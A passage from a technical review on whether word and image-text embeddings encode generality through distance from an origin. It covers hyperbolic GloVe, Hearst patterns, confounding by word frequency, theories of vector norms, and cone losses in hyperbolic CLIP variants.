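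Le and colleagues instead embedded the same pairs in a twenty-dimensional hyperbolic space. Each word has a cone that opens away from the origin, and training pushes the word's hyponyms into its cone. Words near the origin have wider cones. A Möbius translation would change the widths, so this loss fixes the origin, unlike the loss of hyperbolic GloVe. Le and colleagues also used the cones to infer relations missing from the text. For example, they inferred that a male horse is an equine from two pairs in the text, "a male horse is a horse" and "a horse is an equine".

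| Source of information about generality | HyperLex | WBLESS |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequency alone | 0.279 | no figure |
| Context entropy, with cosine similarity | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| Context inclusion (invCL) | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Hyperbolic GloVe ($x^2$), frequency lists | 0.341 | 0.652 |
| Hyperbolic GloVe ($x^2$), 20+20 WordNet words | 0.344 | 0.781 |
| Hyperbolic GloVe ($x^2$), 400+400 WordNet words | 0.421 | 0.790 |
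| Hearst patterns, raw counts | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Hearst patterns, corrected and compressed | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Hearst patterns, hyperbolic cones (Le and colleagues) | 0.59 | 0.909 |
| WordNet is-a pairs (Nickel and Kiela) | 0.512 | 0.86 |

Le and colleagues attribute their lead over Țifrea and colleagues to the patterns. The patterns probably explain most of it, but the two studies differ in other ways. Le and colleagues' score also reflects whether two words are related, because a hyponym has to lie inside its hypernym's cone. Their text included news as well as Wikipedia, and they tested only the nouns in HyperLex.

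Word vectors can capture pattern-like information if their contexts record grammar. *Relations such as Hypernymy* (2016) describes a classifier trained on labelled is-a pairs, with vectors based on grammatical contexts. The classifier learned features that were nearly all Hearst patterns, especially "such as", although its input contained only the vectors and the labels. An earlier analysis of vectors built from plain windows of words found no such features. GloVe also uses plain windows, so its embeddings probably contain little of this information, whichever axis one chooses.

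Patterns could still help to choose the axis. One can count how often each word appears as the hypernym in a pattern and how often as the hyponym. Words that are nearly always hypernyms would form the general set, and words that are nearly always hyponyms would form the specific set. Context entropy could produce similar lists from the co-occurrence table that GloVe already uses. Țifrea and colleagues tried neither method. Both would avoid WordNet's uneven depth, and the pattern lists would work in any specialised field with enough text.

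## Telling generality apart from word frequency

General words tend to be more common than specific ones, so an axis that measures only word frequency can do quite well on a test of generality. This is how frequency alone reaches 0.279 on HyperLex. The risk of mistaking frequency for generality is most obvious with the frequency lists of Țifrea and colleagues, but it remains with WordNet reference words, because the words at the top of WordNet, like *object*, also tend to be more common than the animal and plant names at the bottom.

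### How often the commoner word is the hypernym

Bott, Schlechtweg and Schulte im Walde, in *More than just Frequency?*, tested whether various methods could pick out the hypernym in pairs of nouns with a known is-a relation, such as *fish/cod*. They used 106,397 pairs from the English WordNet and 102,714 from GermaNet, its German counterpart, and kept compounds like *dog/lapdog* separate because they are too easy. Choosing the more common word was right for 73.19% of the English pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

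They compared this with four methods that need no labelled pairs. Two of these, invCL and the older WeedsPrec, measure inclusion. WeedsPrec is the share of one word's context counts that comes from contexts it shares with the other word. The other two are SLQS, based on the entropy of a word's contexts, and its variant based on the word's own entropy. BLESS, in the last column, is the collection of concrete nouns that WBLESS comes from.

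| Method | WordNet (%) | GermaNet (%) | BLESS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | 73.19 | 73.66 | 62.30 |
| WeedsPrec | 72.22 | 74.01 | 57.52 |
| invCL | 72.97 | 73.92 | 63.05 |
| Word's own entropy | 71.82 | 74.40 | 58.56 |
| SLQS | 65.05 | 70.38 | 71.80 |

The first four rows are similar because the methods mostly give the same answers. Bott and colleagues sorted the WordNet pairs by the hypernym's frequency minus the hyponym's and cut the list into ten equal groups. Frequency, WeedsPrec, invCL and the word's own entropy are almost always right in the first seven groups, where the hypernym is more common, and mostly wrong in the last two, where the hyponym is more common. A common word appears with more context words than a rare one, so it covers more of the rare word's contexts, whatever the two words mean. Its own contexts also look more varied.

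SLQS does worse than the others in the first seven groups and better in the last two. Its lower overall accuracy on WordNet is therefore misleading. A method that gets 72% by copying frequency is no more informative than a word count, but SLQS gets some pairs right that a word count gets wrong.

### Frequency in the positions of words

Generality is also hard to tell apart from word frequency in embeddings. *Embedding Text in Hyperbolic Spaces* (Dhingra, Shallue and colleagues, 2018) trained a hyperbolic embedding on word co-occurrences from a text of 17 million words, using Nickel and Kiela's loss. The rank correlation between a word's inverse frequency and its radius was 0.77, so rare words were generally further from the origin. Dhingra and colleagues took this as a sign of specificity, since *bulldogs*, for example, has a larger radius than *dog*.

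*Dog* occurs 566 times and has a radius of 3.21, while *dogs* occurs 184 times and has a radius of 4.27, even though the plural is no more specific than the singular. Frequency doesn't fully explain the radius either, since *banks* is more common than *bankruptcy* but has a larger radius. When Dhingra and colleagues used the norm to score HyperLex, their best result was 0.259, slightly below the result for frequency alone.

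Saxena, Chaudhary and Meng (2022), in *Cross-lingual Word Embeddings in Hyperbolic Space*, found nearly the same correlation, 0.747, in an embedding of German and English words. They trained it on 2.5 million pairs of translated sentences, using Țifrea and colleagues' code for a hyperbolic version of word2vec. The norms of their example words range only from 0.606 to 0.665, which corresponds to radii of 1.41 to 1.60. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the values, so the correlation with frequency can be high even when the norms differ this little. The same embedding scored only 0.183 on the English HyperLex.

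These correlations don't show whether rare words lie further out because they are specific or because they are rare. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, separated the two explanations by putting all the words of Wikipedia in random order, which keeps every word's frequency but destroys the information in its contexts. They trained three kinds of embedding on the shuffled text: GloVe, skip-gram (the main version of word2vec) and FastText, which also uses parts of words.

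The average cosine similarity differed between common and rare words in all 78 combinations of settings, whereas it would have been the same if the embeddings contained nothing about frequency. In a PCA, the two directions along which the skip-gram vectors varied most were closely related to frequency, even more so than in vectors trained on the real text. Valentini and colleagues had scaled every vector to length 1 before this analysis, so frequency affects the directions of the vectors as well as their norms. Replacing radius with height therefore may not remove the effect of frequency.

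The result is surprising for GloVe because its biases should be able to account for frequency. In shuffled text, the expected co-occurrence count of two words is proportional to the product of their frequencies, so its logarithm is a sum of one term per word. The biases can fit that sum without the vectors.

The pairs that GloVe leaves out may be part of the explanation. Suppose two rare words would co-occur 0.1 times on average by chance. Usually they never do, and GloVe leaves out the pair. If they co-occur once, the count is ten times its expected value, and training can fit the excess in the log count, $\ln 10$ or 2.3, by pulling the vectors together. Pairs of common words have no such excess. A single co-occurrence has a weight of only 0.03, but rare words have many such pairs. Hyperbolic GloVe has the same biases and leaves out the same pairs, so it probably has this problem too.

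### Two theories of the norm

One theory predicts a direct link between norm and frequency. In *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015), a slowly drifting vector $c$ represents what the text is about, and each word $w$ appears with probability $e^{\langle c,v_w\rangle}/Z$, where $v_w$ is the word's vector and $Z$ is nearly constant. To get the word's overall frequency, we average over $c$, which the model assumes is spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1. In $d$ dimensions, the inner product is then roughly normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance $\lVert v_w\rVert^2/d$. The exponential of such a variable averages $e^{\lVert v_w\rVert^2/2d}$, so

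$$\log p(w)=\frac{\lVert v_w\rVert^2}{2d}-\log Z$$

*On the Curious Case of ℓ2 norm of Sense Embeddings* (Zhou and Bollegala, 2022) extended this to embeddings with a separate vector for each meaning of a word. The correlation between log frequency and squared norm was moderate, at 0.437 for GloVe and 0.440 for skip-gram. There was no such correlation for vectors from BERT, a language model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it.

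Common words have longer vectors under this theory, but they lie closer to the origin in Dhingra and colleagues' embedding. The direction of the effect depends on how a model handles frequency. The model above has no biases, so a vector's norm has to reflect the word's frequency. Skip-gram learns to distinguish a word's real contexts from words drawn at random, and common words are frequent in both.

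Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, worked out what the norm measures in that case. Let $p(c)$ be the share of context word $c$ in the whole text and $p(c\mid w)$ its share in the contexts of $w$. The information gain of $w$ is the KL divergence between the two:

$$\mathrm{KL}(w)=\sum_c p(c\mid w)\,\ln\frac{p(c\mid w)}{p(c)}$$

The gain of a word $w$ measures how much seeing $w$ changes our expectations about the words around it. In one corpus, *the* has a gain of 0.04, because it appears almost everywhere, and *stenella*, a genus of dolphins, has a gain of 10.24. A broad word should change our expectations less than a narrow one, so a low gain suggests generality, although *the* is not a general concept in the way *animal* is.

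If training is perfect, $p(c\mid w)$ is proportional to $q(c)\,e^{\langle u_w,v_c\rangle}$, where $q$ is the distribution of the randomly drawn words and $u_w$ and $v_c$ are the word and context vectors. For distributions of this form, the Fisher metric is the covariance matrix $G$ of the context vectors. As with Gaussians, the KL divergence between nearby distributions is about half the squared Fisher distance. Oyama and colleagues show that the average word vector $\bar u$, weighted by frequency, can stand in for the text as a whole, which gives

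$$2\,\mathrm{KL}(w)\approx(u_w-\bar u)^{\top}G\,(u_w-\bar u)$$

The right-hand side is a squared radius, measured from the average word vector $\bar u$ on a scale set by the context vectors. Adding the same vector to every word vector doesn't change it, because $\bar u$ shifts by the same amount. The origin given by the theory therefore works wherever training placed the embedding.

Even without this centring and rescaling, the squared norm follows information gain well. Among words with more than a thousand occurrences, a linear fit on information gain explained 83% of the variation in squared norm, compared with about 40% for a fit on log frequency. But the training has to run long enough. After ten passes through Wikipedia instead of a hundred, the link between rarity and norm reversed for words with fewer than a hundred occurrences, which had shorter vectors.

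Information gain is also biased by word frequency. A word that occurs ten times, with a window of ten words on each side, has only 200 context words. Even if these were a random sample of the text, their distribution would differ greatly from that of the whole vocabulary, and the estimated gain would be large. Oyama and colleagues measured this error on shuffled text, where the true gain is zero, and subtracted it. Retraining the embedding on shuffled text would have taken too much computation, so they corrected the squared norm by subtracting the third percentile of squared norms among words of similar frequency.

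They then tried to pick the hypernym in each word pair from four collections, separating pairs where the hypernym is more common from pairs where the hyponym is more common. The first two columns below show averages over the four collections. The last column weights all 8,158 pairs equally, and the hypernym is the more common word in about two-thirds of them.

| Score | Hypernym commoner (%) | Hyponym commoner (%) | All pairs (%) |
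|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | 100 | 0 | 67.5 |
| SLQS | 82.7 | 42.8 | 70.3 |
| Information gain | 96.5 | 17.8 | 70.9 |
| Information gain, corrected | 65.9 | 62.9 | 64.5 |
| Squared norm | 94.1 | 24.9 | 71.7 |
| Squared norm, corrected | 75.9 | 61.8 | 70.4 |

The uncorrected norm gives the wrong answer three times out of four when the hyponym is more common than the hypernym. After correction, it does better than chance both on these pairs and on pairs where the hypernym is more common, so it contains some information about generality that frequency doesn't. But overall accuracy falls slightly, because the correction loses more correct answers on the second group, which is larger, than it gains on the first.

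### The case for keeping frequency

That fall in accuracy is a reason not to treat frequency purely as an error. Every spaniel is a dog, so people have more occasions to use the word *dog* than the word *spaniel*. If writers chose the level of detail at random, broader words would be more common because they apply to more things. But in practice writers prefer some levels, such as *dog* over *mammal*. Despite their correction, Oyama and colleagues also accept that part of the link between frequency and information gain is genuine.

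Chang and colleagues found that scores that retain word frequency detect hypernyms better. They compared scoring methods by average precision on ten collections of word pairs, using raw context counts. The difference in frequency scored 31.5%, compared with 27.6% for the difference in the words' own entropy and 23.2% for random scores. An inclusion measure they designed, which first scales each word's contexts to the same total so that common words have no automatic advantage, scored 28.2%. They suggest that Gaussian embeddings do poorly partly because frequency is hard to retain in a Gaussian, whose total probability is always 1.

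However, frequency depends on the choice of text. Chang and colleagues got better results from the first part of their Wikipedia corpus than from the whole. They suspect this is because the articles were sorted by title, which made words such as *animal* and *mammal* three to four times as frequent in that part as in the rest. A generality score based on frequency therefore differs between the two parts, even though the words mean the same thing in both.

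Whether to remove the effect of word frequency depends on the purpose. A program that has to guess which of two words is the hypernym should use frequency, because it is easy to compute and usually gives the right answer. To show that a coordinate measures generality, a researcher has to show that it contains information that frequency doesn't.

### Tests that separate the two

The simplest test is to report accuracy separately for pairs where the hypernym is more common and pairs where the hyponym is, as Oyama and colleagues did, or for finer groups, as Bott and colleagues did. A coordinate that just tracks frequency will score close to 0% on pairs where the hyponym is more common, while one that is independent of frequency will score about the same on both groups. The test needs only word counts and the finished embedding. However, the pairs with a more common hyponym are not a random sample,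 since they probably include many hyponyms that are common because of some other meaning.

A second test changes the reference words instead of the scoring. One would pair each general word with a specific word of about the same frequency, perhaps a rare abstract noun with the name of a fairly rare dog breed. If the axis still works, a difference in frequency between the two sets can't be the reason. The frequency lists differ in frequency by design, but the WordNet lists could easily be changed to match. Even with matched lists, height could still be related to frequency in the rest of the vocabulary, so this needs checking too.

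The third test is a partial correlation, which measures how well height predicts the human ratings after removing what frequency predicts. Let $a$ be the correlation of the height score with the ratings, $b$ that of frequency with the ratings, and $r$ that of the height score with frequency. The partial correlation is

$$\frac{a-rb}{\sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-b^2)}}$$

The main text of *Poincaré GloVe* reports none of these three tests. Țifrea and colleagues list the frequency score next to their own results, but they don't give $r$, the correlation between their score and frequency. Their results still allow us to calculate a minimum for the partial correlation. When $a$ is larger than $b$, the expression above is smallest at $r=b/a$, where it equals $\sqrt{(a^2-b^2)/(1-b^2)}$. With $b=0.279$, this gives:

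| Model and reference words | HyperLex | Smallest possible partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| $\cosh^2 x$, frequency lists | 0.284 | 0.06 |
| $x^2$, frequency lists | 0.341 | 0.20 |
| $x^2$, 20+20 WordNet words | 0.344 | 0.21 |
| $x^2$, 400+400 WordNet words | 0.421 | 0.33 |

With 800 WordNet words, the axis therefore contains much information that frequency doesn't, whatever the value of $r$. The calculation assumes that frequency in their own text would also score 0.279, which is probably about right because Chang and colleagues got 0.276 with counts from part of Wikipedia. But the minimum applies to HyperLex as a whole, and the axis could still be wrong about most pairs in which the hyponym is the more common word.

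WBLESS provides weaker evidence in the same direction. In BLESS, word frequency correctly identifies the hypernym only 62% of the time, so it probably can't explain most of the axis's 0.790 accuracy on WBLESS. Measuring the accuracy of frequency alone on WBLESS would show how much it explains.

A more direct test is to change a word's frequency and see whether its position changes. Valentini and colleagues did this with ordinary embeddings by deleting random sentences that contained *he*, until its count fell from about 12 million to 10,000. Because the deletions were random, *he* still appeared in about the same kinds of context. Yet in GloVe, *war* and *battle*, which had been closer to *he* than to *she*, ended up closer to *she*. For hyperbolic GloVe, one could delete most of the sentences that contain *animal*, retrain, and check whether *animal* still ranks above *dog*. This would require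 a full training run for each set of words, but it would show how much of a word's height comes from its frequency.

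## Distance from the origin in image and text models

Training doesn't fix a frame for the embeddings described so far, so someone has to choose one afterwards. Some image-text models instead have a training loss that refers to the origin, so moving the whole embedding would change the loss. Their designers intended distance from the origin to measure how specific an item is. This design fixes the frame, but it doesn't guarantee that distance from the origin measures generality after training.

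These models build on CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP uses one neural network to turn images into vectors and another to do the same for text. Training brings each image close to its own caption and keeps it away from the other captions in the batch. CLIP scales every vector to length 1, so all items are equally far from the origin and this distance can't hold any information.

### Cones that open away from the origin

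*Hyperbolic Image-Text Representations* (Desai, Nickel and colleagues, 2023) introduced MERU, a hyperbolic version of CLIP. MERU keeps CLIP's two networks but no longer scales their output vectors to length 1. It places each image or text in hyperbolic space in the direction of its vector, with longer vectors further from the origin. One part of the loss works like CLIP's, but uses hyperbolic distance instead of cosine similarity. Alone, this part would leave the embedding's position undetermined, as in hyperbolic GloVe.

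The second part ties the embedding to the origin. Desai and colleagues treat a caption as more general than its image, because the same caption could describe many other images. Every caption has an entailment cone, which opens away from the origin like the cones that Le and colleagues used for Hearst patterns, and its image should lie inside. The half-angle of the cone at caption $x$ is

$$\text{aper}(x)=\arcsin\frac{2K}{\sqrt{c}\,\rho},\qquad K=0.1$$

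Here $\rho$ is the caption's norm in the Lorentz model, and $-c$ is the curvature of the space. The formulas in earlier sections have $c=1$, and a smaller $c$ makes the space flatter. MERU learns $c$ during training, starting from 1, with a lower limit of 0.1. The loss compares the half-angle with the exterior angle, which is the angle at $x$ between the line that continues straight away from the origin and the line to the image $y$:

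$$L(x,y)=\max\big(0,\ \text{ext}(x,y)-\text{aper}(x)\big)$$

The loss is zero if the image is inside the caption's cone. Cones are wider near the origin, so a caption that has to cover many different images should end up there.

*Compositional Entailment Learning for Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models* (Pal, van Spengler and colleagues, 2024) added parts of images and captions. Its model, HyCoCLIP, treats a crop that shows one object as more general than the whole image, which also shows the object's surroundings, and a phrase as more general than the caption it comes from. The loss has four cone terms, which place the image in the caption's cone, the crop in the phrase's cone, the image in the crop's cone, and the caption in the phrase's cone. "More general" here means less detailed, which isn't quite the is-a relation. "A dog" is less detailed than "a dog on a beach", but it doesn't name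 a broader category than *dog*.

*PHyCLIP* (2025) uses many hyperbolic spaces side by side, much like the fifty discs of Țifrea and colleagues. It is designed to represent is-a hierarchies within individual spaces, and to represent scenes with several objects by combining those spaces.

### From a photograph to the origin

Desai and colleagues tested MERU by moving from a photograph's embedding to the origin in fifty equal steps and looking up the nearest text at each step. From a photograph of a Bengal cat, the path passed a description of the whole scene, then *bengal*, *cat* and *domestic*. From one of the Brooklyn Bridge, it passed *new york city*, *city*, *outdoors* and *day*. A less convincing path started at a white horse and passed *equine* and *equestrian*, but then *beauty*, *female* and *fluffy*. CLIP's paths usually passed far fewer texts.

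MERU's captions also lie closer to the origin than its images. This is weak evidence that radius tracks generality, because the cone loss trains the model to place them that way. The order among the texts is more interesting, since MERU's loss never compares two texts. But every path from a photograph ends near the origin, where the nearest texts are those with the smallest norms, whatever the photograph shows. So a few plausible paths can't show that the radius orders texts correctly in general.

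Pal and colleagues found similar paths in HyCoCLIP. In their histograms of norms, phrases were clearly closer to the origin than captions, but crops were only slightly closer than whole images. They point out that many crops are almost identical to the full image.

### How curved the trained models are

In *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?*, Kim, Kim and Jang (2026) examined seven released models: three versions of MERU and two each of HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP. They also trained new versions of all three model types on 13.1 million image-text pairs, so they could change one setting at a time.

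They first measured how much curvature the embeddings experience. The value of $c$ doesn't show this by itself, because even a strongly curved space looks flat to points that are all close to the origin. Kim and colleagues therefore use the dimensionless radius

$$u=\sqrt{c}\,\rho$$

When $c=1$, $u$ is the hyperbolic sine of the radius. A circle at dimensionless radius $u$ is longer than a flat circle with the same radius by the factor

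$$H(u)=\frac{u}{\operatorname{arsinh}u}$$

The cone formula contains the same product, so the half-angle is $\arcsin(0.2/u)$. The half-angle reaches 90° at $u=0.2$, and the software keeps it at 90° for smaller $u$.

| Item | $u$ | Extra length of the circle | Half-angle of the cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average phrase in HyCoCLIP | 0.10 | 0.2% | 90° |
| Average caption in the largest MERU | 0.19 | 0.6% | 90° |
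| Average image in the largest MERU | 0.28 | 1.3% | 46° |
| Highest value for any image (PHyCLIP) | 0.37 | 2.2% | 33° |
| Point where distortion reaches 10% | 0.84 | 10% | 14° |
| A word halfway to the edge of the Poincaré disc | 1.33 | 21% | 9° |

On the Poincaré disc, a point with $u=0.37$ is only 0.18 from the centre, so these models use a small, nearly flat region around the centre. In the base-size versions of MERU and HyCoCLIP, 95% of the hyperbolic distances that Kim and colleagues checked were within 0.26% of the flat ones, so a flat embedding could have practically the same distances.

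The models stay flat even with a smaller lower limit on $c$. When Kim and colleagues reduced the limit from 0.1 to 0.001, $c$ fell to about 0.009 in the base-size HyCoCLIP. The average image norm rose from 0.64 to 2.02, but $u$ hardly changed, from 0.202 to 0.195. In MERU, $u$ fell from 0.30 to 0.18.

*How Hyperbolic Are Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by training flat models with the same hierarchy losses. The flat models matched the hyperbolic models' scores and had the same distributions of radii. Any ordering by radius therefore seems to come from the loss rather than the curvature. The radius could still be a generality coordinate, since distance from an origin can order words in flat space too.

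### Why wide cones reveal little

Even if nearly every image lies inside its caption's cone, the model may not have learned the hierarchy, because the cones may be very wide. In the versions that Kim and colleagues trained with the usual limit on $c$, the captions' cones opened to the full 90°, so each one covers half the space. The share of images outside the cone was at most 0.4% for HyCoCLIP, 3 to 5% for MERU and 9 to 14% for PHyCLIP. In the released HyCoCLIP, captions have an average $u$ of 0.12 and images 0.20. With these values, an image is inside the cone whenever its direction from the origin is within about 53° of the caption's.

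The cones still distinguish true pairs from random ones in most cases, because an image usually points in roughly the same direction as its caption, but CLIP's part of the loss already encourages this. Checking the relation in reverse doesn't help either. Captions almost never lie inside their images' cones, but this would be true of any model whose images are further from the origin than its captions.

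Training can also reduce the cone loss by lowering $c$, without improving the order of the embeddings. The cone of a caption with norm 0.6 has a half-angle of 19° when $c=1$ and 90° when $c=0.1$. Lowering $c$ widens every cone in the model, so images that were outside their captions' cones end up inside them.

To see whether this happens in practice, Kim and colleagues recorded how each part of the loss changed $c$ in six training runs, three each for MERU and HyCoCLIP. While $c$ fell from 1 to its limit of 0.1, the cone loss pushed it down at every step. In the median step of each run, this push was 10 to 140 times as strong as the distance loss's, even after accounting for the cone loss's smaller weight.

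But the cone loss is only one cause. When Kim and colleagues removed it, $c$ still fell to 0.1, but took about 10,000 steps instead of 7,400. In these runs, $u$ briefly rose to between 1.6 and 1.7, well into the curved region, and then shrank. In two runs that they extended to 40,000 steps, it fell to about 0.10. Part of the shrinkage may come from weight decay, a routine setting that pulls a network's parameters towards zero. So a better cone loss may not be enough to keep an embedding in the curved region.

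### The shuffle test

Kim and colleagues then tested directly whether general words are closer to the origin than specific ones. They used CIFAR-100, an image collection whose 100 classes are grouped into 20 superclasses. *Dolphin*, for example, belongs to *aquatic mammals*. For each class, they checked whether its name had a larger norm than the name of its superclass. Many pairs can be in this order for irrelevant reasons, such as a difference in the length of the names, so they compared the result with those from 10,000 random matchings of classes with superclasses.

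| Released model | True pairs in the right order (%) | Random pairs in the right order (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERU, small | 63 | 62.1 | +0.9 |
| MERU, base | 61 | 61.0 | 0.0 |
| MERU, large | 62 | 62.3 | −0.3 |
| HyCoCLIP, small | 56 | 55.9 | +0.1 |
| HyCoCLIP, base | 35 | 37.1 | −2.1 |
| PHyCLIP, base | 42 | 44.2 | −2.2 |
| PHyCLIP, large | 18 | 22.9 | −4.9 |

The largest gap is about 5 points, in the wrong direction. Among the retrained models, the largest positive gap was 9.5 points, in a single run. No positive result appeared in all three runs of any base-size model.

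With only 100 pairs, the test could easily miss a true effect of 5 or even 10 points. When Kim and colleagues planted an artificial signal in simulated data, the gap had to reach about 13.5 points before the test had an 80% chance of detecting it.

The test also removes part of what a generality coordinate should measure. If every class were further out than every superclass, true and random pairs would always be in the right order, and the gap would be zero. The comparison can detect an order that is specific to the true pairs, such as *dolphin* being further out than *aquatic mammals* in particular, but not a general tendency for specific names to be further out.

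The uncorrected shares include this tendency, but they vary too much to be reassuring. In the retrained base-size MERU, 80 to 85% of pairs were in the right order. HyCoCLIP had 22 to 38% in the right order with the usual limit on $c$ and 63 to 74% with the relaxed limit. Relaxing the limit raised PHyCLIP's share from 17–24% to 62–64%. So the same training method can put superclasses farther from the origin than their classes or closer to it, depending on the limit on $c$, which has nothing to do with meaning.

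### Signals that remain

Kim and colleagues say their results don't show that hierarchy is absent, and some of their other tests found traces of it. One test compared the norm of each superclass with the norms of its own classes, after correcting for the length of the names. The released base-size MERU showed a small tendency in the expected direction ($p=0.0003$), but the test detected none in HyCoCLIP or PHyCLIP. The test doesn't show whether MERU's norms add any information beyond what the directions of its vectors contain.

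A second test used pairs closer to HyCoCLIP's training, each with a phrase and the full caption of the same image. The caption was farther from the origin than the phrase in 98% of the 935 pairs for the released HyCoCLIP and in 83% for MERU. In both models, true pairs were in the right order clearly more often than random ones. MERU's training doesn't use phrases, so its result can't come from direct training on this relation. Both results fit the idea that the radius is a better measure of how much detail a text contains than of how broad a category is.

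Kim and colleagues also replaced the informal paths from photographs with a stricter test. They started from the names of 200 image classes, moved towards the origin in twenty steps, and looked up the nearest term at each step. When the only candidates were the class's own hypernyms in WordNet, MERU's paths skipped many of them but reached the rest in mostly the right order, with a rank correlation of about 0.74. HyCoCLIP scored 0.36 and PHyCLIP 0.29. When the candidates included all classes and hypernyms, the paths mostly led to unrelated terms. At the worst step, between 87% and 99% of the paths in each model landed on the same wrong term.

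The radius therefore contains some information about order along a single branch, at least in MERU, but it isn't reliable enough to find a word's hypernyms among all other words.

### Repairing the cone loss

Huynh, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *ARGENT*, found the same weakness in the cone loss but focused on the other factor in $u$, the caption's norm. A model can widen a caption's cone by shrinking this norm as well as by lowering $c$. HyCoCLIP controls the width by multiplying the half-angle by an adjustable factor, which Huynh and colleagues consider makeshift.

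Their model, ARGENT, is trained to reduce the exterior angle itself, ignoring the cone's width, so widening the cones no longer lowers the loss. The angle is zero only when the specific item lies directly behind the general one, as seen from the origin. For a crop and its full image, the angle is multiplied by $1-e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance between the two, so the loss hardly affects crops that are almost identical to the full image.

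On its own, the new loss drives the embedding away from the origin and spreads it too thinly. Huynh and colleagues therefore add the term $\rho^2-\ln\rho$, which penalises very small or very large norms and is lowest at $\rho=0.71$. If $c$ stays at 0.1, that corresponds to $u=0.22$, so the added term doesn't obviously make the embedding more curved. Kim and colleagues couldn't check this because the trained models weren't available at the time.

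ARGENT does better than HyCoCLIP on most of Huynh and colleagues' tests. In their own test of hierarchy, a model has to score an image's captions, which range from vague to detailed, above captions of other images. The base-size ARGENT ranked a random correct caption above a random wrong one 99.4% of the time, compared with 97.2% for HyCoCLIP and 55.5% for MERU. However, this test scores captions by the same exterior angle that ARGENT is trained to reduce. The wrong captions are also unrelated to the image, so a model can do well by recognising related items without knowing which caption is more general. A plot of the captions gives more direct evidence. The levels of detail are clearly separate in ARGENT but bunched together near the origin in HyCoCLIP.

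### Choosing a root for ordinary CLIP

Ordinary CLIP has no cone loss, and all its vectors have length 1, so they are all the same distance from the origin. To read generality from distance, one has to choose another point as the root. Desai and colleagues averaged the vectors of all their training images and captions and scaled the result to length 1. The distances of captions and images from this root largely overlapped.

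Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2024), in *Emergent Visual-Semantic Hierarchies in Image-Text Representations*, chose the vector that CLIP gives to an empty text, because an empty caption could accompany practically any image. For vectors of length 1, the distance between an item $e$ and the root $r$ satisfies

$$\lVert e-r\rVert^2=2-2\langle e,r\rangle$$

On the sphere, ranking texts by distance from the root is therefore the same as ranking them by their coordinate along the direction of $r$. Rotating the whole embedding doesn't change this ranking, just as it doesn't change distance from a named word.

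There is some reason to expect general texts near the middle of the embedding. According to *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2026), images already have a rough hierarchy in their raw pixels, and even an untrained CLIP network preserves it. Training then pulls each text towards the average of the images it describes, so *animal* would end up among all the animal images and *dog* among the dog images.

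To test their root, Alper and Averbuch-Elor built HierarCaps, which has 1,000 test images with four captions each, ranging from a term like *animal* to a full sentence. They scored how well distance from the root reproduced the captions' order, with 1 for a perfect order and 0 for chance. The base-size CLIP scored 0.89, and MERU, measured from its own origin, scored 0.79. CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs and MERU from 12 million, so the scores aren't a fair comparison of the two geometries. The more specific captions are also usually longer, so distance from an empty text may partly measure length.

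Huynh and colleagues add that this score weights all mistakes equally, so swapping *people* with *a group of people* counts as much as swapping two captions that differ in important details.

HyperLex is a better check because it pairs single words. Alper and Averbuch-Elor scored its pairs by the exterior angle, with the empty text in place of the origin. They also fine-tuned each model's text network on captions arranged from general to specific.

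| Model | HyperLex, original model | HyperLex, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, base | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| CLIP, large | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| OpenCLIP, base | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| OpenCLIP, huge | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| ALIGN | 0.35 | 0.44 |

OpenCLIP is a public reimplementation of CLIP, and ALIGN is a similar model. The original base-size CLIP, whose frame comes from a single empty text, does slightly better than hyperbolic GloVe, which scored 0.421 with 800 WordNet reference words. Unlike the score of Țifrea and colleagues, though, the exterior angle also reflects whether two words are related.

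The same choice of root fails almost completely in the largest OpenCLIP model, even though it matches images with captions better than the others. Finding a better root may not solve this, because Alper and Averbuch-Elor also tried adjusting the root while keeping all the other vectors fixed, and found that this was not enough.

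## Where a generality coordinate comes from in word co-occurrence

Ordinary word vectors lie in flat space, and their training doesn't single out a direction, because rotating all the vectors together leaves the loss unchanged. In GloVe, shifting the word vectors can also leave the loss unchanged, because the biases can compensate, but word2vec has no such biases. The axes therefore have to come from how the vectors are distributed or from reference words. Most researchers put the mean at the origin and use the principal axes, the directions in which the vectors vary most. Whether one of these axes orders words from general to specific depends on the co-occurrence counts. A theory from 2026 predicts that such an axis exists but isn't among the first principal axes.

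### Centring and principal axes

Centring subtracts the average word vector from every word vector. This preserves the distances between word vectors but can change their cosine similarities a lot. In the embeddings that Mu and Viswanath (2017) examined in *All-but-the-Top*, the average vector was between about a sixth and a half as long as a typical word vector. For GloVe, the average vector's length was 3.15, and a typical word vector's was 8.30.

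PCA then finds the principal axes, which are at right angles to each other. If the embedding is rotated, PCA finds the same axes, rotated along with the words. It determines each axis only up to sign, so one still needs a word like *entity* to tell which end is general.

Mu and Viswanath also removed the top axes, roughly one for every hundred dimensions, by setting every word's coordinate on them to zero. Unlike centring, this changes the distances between words. They did it because a few directions dominate the vectors, and the top two mostly follow word frequency. For GloVe, centring and removing two axes raised the correlation with human similarity ratings from 0.41 to 0.45 on one test, SimLex, but lowered it from 0.77 to 0.74 on another, RG65. *An Empirical Study on Post-processing Methods for Word Embeddings* (2019) warns that the removed axes may also contain information about how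 words are related. They could also contain information about generality, since general words tend to be common.

### Rotations that favour topics

An axis with high variance need not have a simple meaning. Varimax, a method that psychologists have used since the 1950s, rotates the principal axes so that each word has a few large coordinates and many close to zero. If $z_{i\ell}$ is the coordinate of word $i$ on axis $\ell$, after scaling all axes to equal variance, varimax looks for the rotation that maximises

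$$\sum_{i,\ell} z_{i\ell}^4$$

A word at (0.71, 0.71) adds 0.5 to this sum. If the axes turn so that the word is at (1, 0), it adds 1.

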